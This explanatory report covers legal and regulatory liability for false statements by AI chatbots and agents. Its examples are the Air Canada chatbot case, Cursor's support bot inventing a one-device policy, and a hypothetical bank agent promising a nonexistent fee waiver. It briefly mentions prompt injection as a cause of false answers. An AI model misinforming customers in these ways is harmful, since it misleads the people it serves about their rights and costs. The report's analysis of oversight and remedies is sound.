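Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a static page or in a chat. The famous phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's paraphrase of the airline's argument. A lawyer quoted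 by Pinsent Masons thought the airline was drawing on vicarious liability, the doctrine that makes employers liable for what their employees do at work.

The airline's argument was poor in either form. Hoyle (2024) pointed out in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an exchange on a mailing list for private-law scholars, that the airline would have lost even if the chatbot had been a person, because putting that person on its website would have given them apparent authority to answer customers.

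On the third element, Rivers held that a company must take reasonable care to ensure its statements are accurate, and that Air Canada had not done so. The airline argued that the right answer was one click away. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust the "Bereavement travel" page more than the chatbot, or should have to check one part of a website against another. He also rejected a defense based on the airline's standard contract terms (its tariff), because the airline had described them without producing them.

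### What the case left open

*Moffatt* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. A small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts. Steve Hedley, who started the mailing-list discussion, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, although the scholars who replied thought the result was right. Rivers did not decide the case on apparent authority. No supplier was a party, so he had no reason to consider how an airline and its chatbot's developer should share the loss.

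The chatbot was probably not an AI agent in the modern sense either. Business Law Today and others have called it an AI chatbot, but an Air Canada spokesperson told National Magazine (*Proving AI's misrepresentations*) that the airline had developed it before generative AI was available. The tribunal heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked.

That gap matters most for the third element. In *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, Sookman (2024) regrets that the tribunal said so little in its decision about why the airline was negligent. Air Canada could have described how it built and tested the chatbot, and argued that it had not been careless even though the answer was wrong. Sookman expects later cases to depend on this kind of evidence.

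A bank with a modern AI agent would have more evidence to offer in its defense, including test results, transcripts and filter records. But no system is perfect, as Gradient Labs' test showed. Whether deploying one is careless depends on how much harm an error does and how much it would have cost to catch. A wrong answer about a $1,200 fee is foreseeable, and a filter that checks every statement about fees against the fee schedule is inexpensive. The bank may be able to excuse the first false answer, but the five-hundredth would be harder to excuse because someone reading the transcripts should have noticed the problem by then.

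If an outsider caused the false statement by prompt injection, the question is whether the bank took reasonable care against a known kind of attack. The statement is still false, but the bank has a better chance of showing that it was careful.

Courts outside Canada would apply somewhat different tests. American judges often start from section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, under which a business is liable if it carelessly supplies false information for others to use in their business transactions. Some states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties to a contract, which could defeat a claim by a bank's customer. English law makes it easier for customers to claim when a false statement led them into a contract, because the Misrepresentation Act 1967 requires the firm to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. That rule would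 have helped Moffatt, who bought tickets, but it may not help the mortgage customers, who were ending a contract.

The bank might also object that "we will waive the fee" is a promise about the future, whereas misrepresentation traditionally concerns existing facts. The customers would answer that the AI agent misdescribed the bank's current policy. That answer should succeed for most wordings of the agent's statement, since the tribunal in *Moffatt* treated a false account of a refund procedure as a misrepresentation.

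Lawyers have used *Moffatt* more than courts have. *Lying Chatbot Makes Airline Liable* (St-Hilaire, 2025), written for the UBC Law Review, analyzed it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. In South Africa, *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, October 2026) still took it as a starting point more than two and a half years after the decision.

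A German court has since reached a similar result for text that a language model did write. On June 9, 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries it puts above search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams, and none of the cited sources supported the connection. Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that the court called the summaries "the defendant's own statements". The publishers were victims of the false statements, not customers who had relied on them, so the case does not settle what a misled customer can recover. Google had also both built the model and offered the service, so the court did not have to decide whether the deploying firm or the supplier was liable.

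### What each customer would recover

A binding promise entitles the customer to what the firm promised. In the mortgage example, that is the $1,200 waiver, regardless of what she would have done without the promise. Damages for misrepresentation put her in the position she would have been in without the false statement, so a court has to decide what she would have done if she had not been misled.

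For example, a customer might repay her mortgage early because of the AI agent's answer, when she would otherwise have waited until the early-repayment fee lapsed. She pays a $1,200 fee and saves $300 in interest. She is $900 worse off than if she had waited, so she recovers $900. The other two rows of the table each change one fact.

| Customer | Binding promise | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
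| Would have waited until the fee lapsed; saved $300 by repaying early | $1,200 | $900 |
| The same, but also paid a $500 penalty for breaking a savings deposit to raise the money | $1,200 | $1,400 |
| Had already sold her home and had to repay anyway | $1,200 | $0 |

Customers can therefore recover more for misrepresentation than by enforcing the promise if relying on the false statement led to other expenses that the bank should have foreseen, but they usually recover less. Suppose again that 60 of the 300 customers had to repay regardless, and that the other 240 each saved $300. The bank would owe $216,000 for misrepresentation, compared with $360,000 if a court found a contract with all 300. It would owe $288,000 if the 240 succeeded in estoppel and the court enforced the waiver in full.

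*Moffatt* is a confusing guide to this calculation. Rivers stated the rule correctly and then awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare with taxes. Moffatt would have saved that amount if the chatbot's answer had been true, so the award looks more like enforcing a promise. Rivers had also found that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, so a strict calculation would have compared the trip Moffatt took with no trip, or with a later one.

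The award is consistent with the rule if a truthful answer would have led Moffatt to request the bereavement fare before flying and receive it, saving the same amount. This reasoning does not apply to the mortgage customers, because no correct answer would have got them a free early repayment. A court that followed the method in *Moffatt* would give each of them $1,200, and the bank would have good grounds to appeal.

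(Rivers also seems to have made two slips of addition. The separate fares and taxes in his decision give a difference of C$670.88, so Moffatt was probably C$20 short. With interest and tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.)

### Deceptive practices in the United States

Consumer-protection law often makes the firm liable without any proof of carelessness. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices business conduct across most of the American economy, considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. The FTC does not have to show that the firm meant to mislead anyone. The law also prohibits unfair practices, which are those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

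The FTC has no authority over banks, but the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 applies similar rules to most consumer finance and also bans "abusive" practices. The Department of Transportation enforces its own ban on unfair and deceptive practices by airlines.

A false statement about a $1,200 fee fits the definition of deception well. All 500 mortgage customers count toward the violation, including the 200 who did nothing, because the test is whether the statement was likely to mislead. Customers cannot sue under either federal statute, so to get their money back they have to rely on a regulator or on state consumer law, which varies widely and in some states exempts banks.

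In June 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal enforcer of the 2010 Act, reported in *Chatbots in consumer finance* that all ten of the largest American commercial banks used chatbots and that about 37% of the population had dealt with one in 2022. The agency wrote that chatbots must comply with the same federal laws as the processes they replace, and that a wrong answer may break the law where the law requires accurate information. It had also received complaints that involved no false answer. One credit-card customer, whose payment was due that day, went in circles with a virtual assistant and expected a late fee.

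The CFPB was more direct in an accompanying post. It said it had repeatedly found that giving inaccurate information can be an unfair, deceptive or abusive practice, including when customer-service staff do so in reply to a question. The same reasoning could easily extend to an AI agent's answers.

Little of this position remains, although the underlying law has not changed. The CFPB has marked the post and the press release as archived content that may be outdated. The chatbot report was still on its website without that label in July 2026. In May 2025 the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The report was not among them, but withdrawing it would have changed little, because a footnote says that it does not interpret any law or impose any duty. The agency's decision, in the same notice, to reduce its enforcement to what statutes require may matter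 more.

Other enforcers keep their powers. The same notice lists state attorneys general, the FTC and the federal bank regulators, though the states' power to enforce the 2010 Act against national banks is limited. A bank would be unwise to treat the CFPB's retreat as permission, since the agency's later leaders could resume enforcing the same statute. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that New York City's consumer-protection department proposed rules on October 20, 2026 that would treat some automated customer service as deceptive.

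### Consumer law in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law across the economy, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on March 9, 2026. The CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's conduct as they would be for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplies the software. It suggests that firms use the guidance in discussions with their suppliers.

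The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 is. A firm breaks the Act, whether or not it was careless, if it gives consumers false information that is likely to change a decision about a purchase or about their rights under a contract. The CMA can fine the firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may make it compensate customers. A bank with a turnover of $5 billion could be fined up to $500 million, though a fine close to that would be unlikely for a $360,000 error that the bank corrected promptly.

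The firm's care still matters in practice. The CMA expects firms to test an AI agent before launch, have someone with suitable experience review its conversations regularly, and fix problems quickly, especially when it talks to many people or to vulnerable ones. One of its examples, an AI agent that keeps giving people wrong information about a product's features or their cancellation rights, is close to the mortgage case. The CMA says a firm should respond by quickly refining the prompts and workflows. The integrator may control both in a bought-in system, so the deploying firm needs a contract that requires such changes to be made within hours.

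A British mortgage customer who wants her money back can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service without waiting for the CMA. The service is a free alternative to the courts and can order a bank to pay compensation without a finding of negligence.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, on which the British rules are based, is similarly strict. Two decisions of the EU's Court of Justice are closely relevant to AI agents, though neither involved one. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company told a customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for. He cancelled from that date and so paid two providers for several days. The court held that one wrong answer to one customer could be a misleading practice, even if the company had made an honest mistake and the customer could have worked out the right date himself. Air Canada's argument about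 the linked page would have failed under this rule too.

In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency's brochure said that it alone could offer rooms at certain hotels on certain dates. The hotels had guaranteed this but then broke the guarantee. The court held that the brochure could be misleading even if the agency had done everything that professional diligence required. Similarly, a bank whose integrator had guaranteed that an AI agent's answers would be accurate might have a good claim against the integrator, but that would not be a defense to the charge of misleading its customers. Since 2022, national laws in the EU must also give consumers harmed by unfair practices a remedy of their own, such as compensation or a price reduction.

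### Cursor's invented policy

Most wrong answers never reach a court or a regulator. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool from the American company Anysphere, found that switching between computers logged them out. One of them wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam", an AI system. The email cited a policy that did not exist, saying that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek.

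Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the story spread among programmers, some of whom said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, apologized on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". The company refunded the developer who had raised the problem and began to label AI-written support emails, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. A software bug on slow connections had caused the logouts.

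Few of these users would have had a claim worth bringing. A customer who cancelled had lost little, though one who had bought a second subscription to satisfy the invented rule could have asked for a refund. The company's larger legal risk probably came from giving the software a human name, Sam. In its guidance, the CMA tells firms to disclose that customers are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, and a programmer who knew that software had written the email might well have asked for a second opinion before cancelling.

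Cursor could settle the matter cheaply because the policy did not exist and the sums were small. A bank that has collected $360,000 in fees has to decide whether to return them, and refunding only the customer who complains most would leave 299 others with the same claim.

### Does a warning help?

Many firms put a line such as "the assistant may be wrong" under the chat window. Air Canada does not appear to have relied on one, so the tribunal in *Moffatt* did not decide whether such a warning protects a firm from liability.

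The firm can argue that customers know AI makes mistakes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that users "need to be responsible for verifying what the models say", a statement the CFPB quoted in its chatbot report. In a negligence claim, this argument bears on the fourth element, reasonable reliance. Sookman told National Magazine that it was an open question whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI when you know it can be unreliable.

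Under English law, a disclaimer may not protect a bank whose AI agent gives a customer a wrong answer about a mortgage. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), the House of Lords first accepted that a careless statement could make someone liable for purely financial loss. The defendant, a merchant bank, still won against a business claimant because it had given its opinion of a client's credit "without responsibility". In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989), a surveyor valuing a modest house for a mortgage lender overlooked a dangerous chimney, which later collapsed. He had disclaimed responsibility to the buyer, but the House of Lords held the disclaimer unreasonable, partly because he knew that buyers like her would rely on his work. A bank that invites customers to ask an AI agent about mortgages looks more like the surveyor than the merchant bank. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair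 notice also does not bind a consumer.

Google argued before a Munich court that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves. According to Heaton, the court replied that a confident, self-contained answer is a statement in its own right, even if a diligent reader could disprove it.

A general warning protects a firm even less against a charge of deception. In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC said that fine print may not cure a misleading claim. A specific answer about a $1,200 fee also outweighs a vague warning.

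A warning that the AI agent may give false answers can hurt the firm, because it proves that the firm expected them. A customer's lawyer would ask what else the firm did about them. A broader disclaimer that claims to remove all liability for the agent's answers carries a further risk if the law does not allow it. In a 2024 circular, the CFPB treated unenforceable terms in consumer contracts as potentially deceptive in themselves. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the statute that the circular interpreted still stands.

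The bank would do better to put the correct information where the customer makes her decision. Suppose the page where she confirms the repayment shows "Early-repayment fee: $1,200. The assistant cannot waive this fee", and asks her to accept the charge. A customer who goes ahead will struggle to prove that she relied on the AI agent, and the bank has corrected the false statement before it cost her anything. Most of the 300 customers would presumably have stopped at that page.

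## What bank regulators require of a firm that buys an agent

The bank's regulators will want to know how it chose the AI agent and who was monitoring it, regardless of what the bank pays its mortgage customers. They can ask even if no customer complains. American regulators have explained what they look for mainly in guidance, which isn't law, though banks have long treated it almost as if it were. In 2026 the regulators began to replace much of that guidance.

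A bank that uses a supplier has the same duties as a bank that does the work itself. Regulators have kept this principle while rewriting their guidance. The current version is in *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), which three agencies issued together. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks such as SoFi's. The other two, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), divide the state-chartered banks between them.

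Having the same duties does not make the bank liable for every mistake its supplier makes. If the law forbids misleading customers even when the bank was careful, the integrator's mistake is no excuse. But if the duty is to run the bank prudently, the bank can defend itself by showing that it chose the integrator sensibly and caught problems early. The guidance is largely about the practices that would let a bank show this. Regulators call these practices *third-party risk management*, and they cover how a firm selects, contracts with, monitors and leaves its suppliers.

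### The 2023 guidance, stage by stage

The agencies divide a supplier relationship into five stages. They expect the most work on "critical activities", which are those that could expose the bank to significant risk if the supplier failed, or that significantly affect customers or the bank's finances. If a bank uses an AI agent to handle every mortgage inquiry, that is probably a critical activity, but reading out branch opening hours is not. The guidance has no section on AI, so the bank has to work out what each stage means for an AI agent.

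**Planning** happens before the bank picks a supplier. The agencies suggest that the bank consider why it wants the arrangement, what it will cost, how the supplier will deal with customers, whether subcontractors will be involved and how the bank would end the arrangement. For the mortgage bank, the important decision is whether the AI agent should discuss early-repayment fees. The bank could let the agent state the standard fee and have it send every question about a waiver to an employee. This restriction is easy to add at this stage and would probably have prevented most of the 500 false statements. Planning also covers the bank's own staff. If a bank halves its call center because the agent handles most conversations, it needs to know who will answer calls when it switches the agent off.

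In **due diligence**, the bank examines the integrator's finances, experience, legal compliance, security, insurance and record of handling incidents. An AI agent also calls for less familiar questions. Has the integrator tested the agent on this bank's procedures, or only on a general benchmark? What does the model provider do with the conversations? Which models does the integrator use, and can it replace one without telling the bank? Gradient Labs' tests showed how much the choice of model can matter.

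The model provider is usually the integrator's subcontractor. The agencies expect a bank to look mainly at how well its supplier oversees subcontractors, rather than investigate every subcontractor itself. This is realistic for an integrator like Sierra, which uses many models, but the bank's knowledge of the model will often be second-hand.

If a supplier refuses to answer a bank's questions, the bank should record what it could not find out, consider the risk, and look for another way to reduce it or for another supplier. So a model provider's refusal to describe its training data does not rule out the purchase. Banks can also share the work of checking suppliers. The FDIC has begun early talks with trade groups about an organization that would certify technology companies that pass voluntary checks, as Lucy (2026) reports in *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks*.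 A certificate could spare a small bank from auditing an integrator's security, but it could not show that the AI agent states the bank's fees correctly.

For the **contract**, the agencies list well over a dozen subjects, including performance measures, audit rights, ownership of data, customer complaints, subcontracting and limits on liability. A bank buying an AI agent would want to turn several of them into specific terms:

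- a measure of accuracy for statements about fees and customers' rights, separate from the overall rate of resolved conversations;
- notice before the integrator changes a model, and time to test the new one;
- access to every transcript and trace, including after the contract ends;
- a deadline in hours for correcting a false answer, and the bank's own power to switch the AI agent off;
- the integrator's responsibility for what its model providers do.

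Banks often lack the bargaining power to get all of this. The agencies also warn against payment terms that encourage a supplier to take inappropriate risks. This is a concern with AI agents because some integrators, including Sierra, charge for each successful outcome, such as a resolved conversation. An integrator on those terms may earn more if the AI agent answers a doubtful question than if it passes the customer to an employee. The bank can correct the incentive by refusing to pay for conversations in which a later review finds a wrong answer.

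**Monitoring** should match the risk. The agencies mention tracking the supplier's performance, audit results, security incidents, changes in subcontractors and trends in customer complaints. An annual review might be enough for a supplier that prints checks, but would be far too infrequent for an AI agent whose model could change several times between reviews.

The mortgage example shows that a little monitoring can be enough to find a problem. Suppose the 500 false statements were spread across 50,000 mortgage conversations, one in every hundred. A random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 63% chance of including at least one false statement, and a sample of 300 would have had a 95% chance. The reviewer would also need to know the fee policy well enough to recognize the mistake. Searching the transcripts for the word "waive" would have been quicker. A bank that did neither would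 have trouble convincing an examiner that the error was hard to detect.

At **termination**, the bank has to move the work elsewhere without disrupting customers, cut off the supplier's access to its systems and settle what happens to the data. For an AI agent, that means revoking its permissions to read or change accounts and having the integrator and the model provider delete customers' information. Before the deletion, the bank should secure its own copy of the transcripts. Without them, the bank in the mortgage example would not know which 200 customers it still has time to warn.

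### The replacement that the agencies proposed in September 2026

On September 11, 2026, the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed replacing the 2023 guidance with a shorter, looser version. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) compares the two.

| Subject | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
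| Responsibility | The bank has the duties it would have if it did the work itself | The bank remains liable for what its suppliers do in regulated banking activities |
| Structure | Five stages, each with a list of factors | Four components: assess the risks, oversee them in proportion, decide which remaining risks to accept, and set up governance |
| Closest attention | "Critical activities" | "Higher-risk" relationships |
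| Subcontractors | Appear among the factors for planning, due diligence, contracts and monitoring | The lists of factors for contracts and monitoring disappear; Morrison Foerster notes no new provision on subcontractors |
| AI | No section on AI; suggests that newer, innovative suppliers may carry more risk | Morrison Foerster notes no provision on AI; more welcoming to newer suppliers |
| Records | An inventory of all third-party relationships | An inventory "may be useful", and can leave out low-risk suppliers |
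| Examiners | No stated deference to the bank's own assessment | Examiners consider the bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk |

On responsibility, then, almost nothing changes. Morrison Foerster tells financial technology companies not to expect their partner banks to scrutinize them any less.

The change for subcontractors could matter more than it appears to. Banks can use the lists in the 2023 guidance as a reminder to ask who the model provider is and what happens when the integrator replaces it. Without those lists, a small bank buying its first AI agent might not ask, though a bank with an experienced technology team still would.

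The definition of a higher-risk relationship also doesn't fit AI agents well. As Morrison Foerster summarizes it, a relationship is higher-risk if its disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law, or could materially harm the bank's financial condition and is reasonably likely to do so. "Disruption" suggests an outage, but the mortgage bank's AI agent gave 500 customers a false answer while working without interruption. Examiners who read the word narrowly could treat an AI agent that misleads customers as a lower risk than a payment system that stops for an hour. The more sensible reading would include a supplier that keeps working but does the job badly, and the agencies could easily clarify this in the final text.

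On November 13 the agencies extended the deadline for comments on the proposal from November 16 to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The Federal Reserve gave the same extension to a separate guide for the traditional community banks it supervises. The 2023 guidance still applies, because the agencies plan to rescind it only when they finish the new version. But a bank that signs a three-year contract for an AI agent this winter will probably spend most of that time under the new text. The bank could reasonably keep using the 2023 lists as a drafting aid, since nothing in the proposal would prevent it.

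### Model-risk guidance that leaves out generative AI

Banks have a separate practice of checking mathematical models, such as those that score borrowers or estimate losses. Under 2011 guidance from the OCC and the Federal Reserve, people who had not built a model were supposed to test whether its design made sense and compare its predictions with what happened. Banks were also supposed to validate models they had bought, even when the seller kept the details secret. Many banks applied the same approach to language models because they had nothing better.

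The agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on April 17, 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, describes a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". An AI agent that writes a sentence about a mortgage fee would fit that definition poorly, and the agencies explicitly excluded generative and agentic AI because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and state that no bank will face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it.

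The exclusion can apply to only part of a product. If an integrator uses a conventional statistical model to estimate how likely a caller is to be a fraudster, the guidance may cover that model, but it excludes the language model that talks to the caller. A bank would do better to test the whole system, because a mistake in either part can harm a customer.

AI agents are still regulated despite the exclusion. Consumer law applies to what they tell customers, and information security law applies to the data they handle. The third-party guidance covers the purchase, and the general duty to operate safely and soundly covers everything the bank does. But in April banks lost a shared method for testing a model. The agencies said they would soon ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI, which suggests that they had not yet decided what should replace it.

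### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

The OCC, acting alone, gave part of an answer on November 4, 2026, when it published *Super Intelligence*, a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The title is misleading, because the term applies to a customer-service chatbot as much as to anything more powerful. In a footnote, the OCC defines "Super Intelligence", or SI, as the technologies formerly called artificial intelligence, along with their promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. It took the term from an executive order. The OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of SI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

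The framework has sixteen components, ranging from privacy to internal audit. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees with drafts. This is a sound way to rank AI agents, but it can lead a bank to underestimate the risk of agents that only talk, like the one in the mortgage example, whose customers cannot easily undo an early repayment.

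That example would score badly on several factors that examiners may consider. The factors listed in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) include how reversible a decision is, how it affects customers and how much autonomy the system has. Before launch, the bank may also write down what the AI agent is for, what it is not for, which systems it can reach and when a human must step in. "Answers questions about mortgages" would be a poor description. A better one would be "States the published fee, and never offers or confirms a waiver", which is specific enough for the integrator to build from and the examiner to check against.

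The board and senior management may name an owner for each use of SI and an executive who answers for the bank's use of it overall. They may also keep a complete inventory and require someone's approval at important points, such as launch. For an AI agent the bank buys, the owner should probably come from the business that knows the subject, because a mortgage manager is more likely than a technology manager to notice that a waiver doesn't exist. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the board may also set a risk appetite for SI, the amount of risk it is willing to accept, but the OCC tells examiners not to require a separate one.

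The OCC distinguishes a human *in* the loop, who reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human *on* the loop, who monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Practical ability is the harder requirement to meet. SoFi's employees have the tools to monitor and intervene, but if each of them could follow 500 of the AI agent's 50,000 weekly conversations, SoFi would need 100 employees to follow them all, which would considerably reduce the savings from automation. A bank therefore has to choose which conversations a person should see, perhaps those about fees, hardship or complaints, and let software monitor the rest.

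How much testing a bank needs, and how independent the testers should be, may depend on the stakes of the particular use. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. An AI agent that answers 99% of mortgage questions correctly has an excellent average, but the bank has a serious problem if the remaining 1% of answers all promise the same nonexistent waiver.

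The OCC's framework makes supplier risk a separate component and groups it with testing, audit and documentation under "assurance", the pillar concerned with evidence that controls continue to work. This grouping suits a bought-in AI agent because the integrator holds much of the evidence and the bank has to obtain it. Other parts of the framework also address suppliers. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may adapt its validation when it relies on third-party models or on models that change continuously, and may reassess privacy when the model or its provider changes.

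A bank may also reassess the AI agent after any "material change", but it is unclear whether this includes an integrator's automatic switches between models. If every switch were material, the bank would never finish reassessing. It could instead approve a fixed set of models, test the AI agent on each of them in advance, and treat only an addition to the set as a material change. The integrator would then have to tell the bank which models are in the set.

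Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to use it to assess themselves. Examiners are not to treat super intelligence as a separate category of risk. Compliance departments will still read the framework closely, because it is the closest thing they have to a list of the examiners' questions. It comes from only one agency, so a state-chartered bank supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC can't assume that its examiners will ask the same questions.

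### How much force guidance has

Banks must follow the statutes Congress passes and the regulations agencies then issue, normally after asking the public for comments. Guidance describes what an agency considers good practice. In 2021 the federal bank regulators each adopted a rule confirming that guidance does not have the force of law and that they will not take enforcement action against a bank for violating it.

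Guidance still had considerable influence, because regulators can act against "unsafe or unsound" practices under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, and for a long time no regulation defined that phrase. Examiners could treat a departure from guidance as a sign of an unsafe practice. They usually responded with a *matter requiring attention*, a confidential written finding of a problem that the bank's management must correct. A bank that ignored one risked a lower rating or a formal order, so most banks complied without disputing whether the guidance was binding.

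Regulators have narrowed this route. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to define an unsafe or unsound practice largely as one that has materially harmed a bank's financial condition or is likely to. They also proposed similar limits on matters requiring attention, which would remain available for violations of law. A joint final rule followed. The OCC then revised its internal policies to focus on issues that materially affect safety, soundness and legal compliance, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. The OCC may still escalate against a large bank over practices that it would treat more leniently in a community bank. In August 2026 it proposed a further rule on matters requiring attention for violations of law (OCC, *2026 bulletins*, 2026).

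The $360,000 in the mortgage example is less than a thousandth of one percent of a $50 billion bank's assets. No examiner could plausibly call this a threat to the bank's financial condition. If the bank had merely failed to check its integrator's references, the OCC would now find it hard to do much about it.

The false statements, however, may violate the law. Bank regulators can enforce the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on deceptive practices against the banks they supervise. An examiner would start with what the AI agent told customers, then use the bank's supplier file to judge how the false statements happened and how serious they were. The drawback of the narrower approach is that examiners are more likely to act after someone has been hurt, whereas they could previously press a bank to fix weak oversight beforehand.

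The *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards* have legal force, despite being called guidelines. They are an appendix to the agencies' regulations, and a regulator can order a bank that falls short to carry out a plan to comply. They require a bank to choose its service providers carefully, bind them by contract to protect customer information and, where the risk justifies it, monitor them. If an AI agent's transcripts leak from the integrator's servers, the regulator can therefore cite a specific, enforceable duty to oversee suppliers, but no equivalent duty covers whether the agent's answers are true.

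### The argument over lighter guidance

The agencies' main complaint about the 2023 guidance is that it turned supplier management into paperwork. According to Morrison Foerster, they want to move away from "overly broad, process-driven approaches" and "check-the-box exercises". They also acknowledge that banks read the guidance as discouraging deals with newer companies. The typical integrator is one of these companies. It may be only a few years old and lacks the long operating history that an examiner would like to see. Under the proposal, a bank could decide that other strengths make up for the short history.

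Michelle Bowman, a Federal Reserve governor, opposed the 2023 guidance when it was issued because she thought small banks would need more help to use it. She became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in 2025. Bank and fintech trade groups published reform proposals in May 2026, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Leading Banking and Fintech Groups Outline Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* (2026).

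The critics' case is clearest on model risk. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the 2011 guidance suited older statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment. But it objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it, so banks would have to guess what counts as a good answer when examiners continue to ask questions.

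The piece also relies on a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, that the 2011 guidance was a rule. This support is weaker than it sounds, because the office was applying the Congressional Review Act, which defines "rule" broadly to decide what agencies must send to Congress. A document can meet that definition without binding any bank. But the piece is right that a bank can learn little from a document's label about how examiners will use it.

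The OCC's framework has since addressed some of this criticism, at least for national banks. It gives them a fair idea of the questions to consider but does not require particular answers. Large banks can probably manage with this because they employ people who can design their own tests. It suits small banks less well. A long list of contract terms is tedious, but a compliance officer with little bargaining power can use it to show an integrator that regulators expect an audit right. A general standard of reasonable judgment gives that officer less leverage.

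### Other regulators' rules for the buying firm

In **Britain**, binding rules keep a financial firm fully responsible for its regulatory obligations when it outsources an important function, and the regulators can fine it for a breach. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers for financial soundness, sets out the details in its supervisory statement *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2021). For important arrangements, it expects audit and access rights, control over further outsourcing and a tested plan for leaving the supplier. The European Union goes further and prescribes contract terms by law in its Digital Operational Resilience Act.

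The PRA also differs from US regulators on model risk. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) includes qualitative outputs in the definition of a model, so a language model can fall within it. The principles apply to banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, mostly larger ones. Such a bank could have to validate its AI agent in the UK even though the agent falls outside the equivalent US guidance.

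In **Singapore**, a legally binding notice from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, has governed banks' outsourcing since December 2024. It sets requirements for contracts, audits, subcontractors and customer information. In November 2025 MAS consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk, which covered generative AI, AI agents and AI bought from third parties. Under the proposed guidelines, firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and apply stricter controls where they rely more heavily on the AI or where an error would do more harm. Departing from MAS guidelines is not an offense, but MAS can take it into account when it assesses a firm's risk.

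**American brokers** must follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body. FINRA reminded them in *Regulatory Notice 21-29* (2021) that they remain responsible for supervising tasks they outsource, and in *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) that its rules apply to generative AI, including tools from a supplier. A broker's messages to customers must be fair and not misleading, whether a person or an AI writes them.

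One FINRA rule is especially hard to apply to AI agents. When a broker makes the same written communication available to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, a senior employee generally has to approve it before use. If a broker's AI agent gave 500 investors the same false statement about a fee, FINRA might ask whether this was one communication that needed approval or 500 separate replies that did not. Nobody can approve a reply before the model writes it, but the broker could approve the instructions and fee information the agent uses, and review samples of its replies.

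**American insurers** answer to state regulators, whose organization, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. About half the states have since issued a version of it. Like the federal guidance for banks, the bulletin is not a law, but it reminds insurers that existing insurance law covers decisions made with AI. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written AI program that covers systems they get from others, investigate the supplier and, where possible, obtain audit rights and a promise to cooperate with regulators' inquiries.

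These provisions also apply to an insurer that builds its AI agent in-house. Travelers has no integrator to investigate for its claims line, but a state regulator could still ask what it did to assess OpenAI's models.

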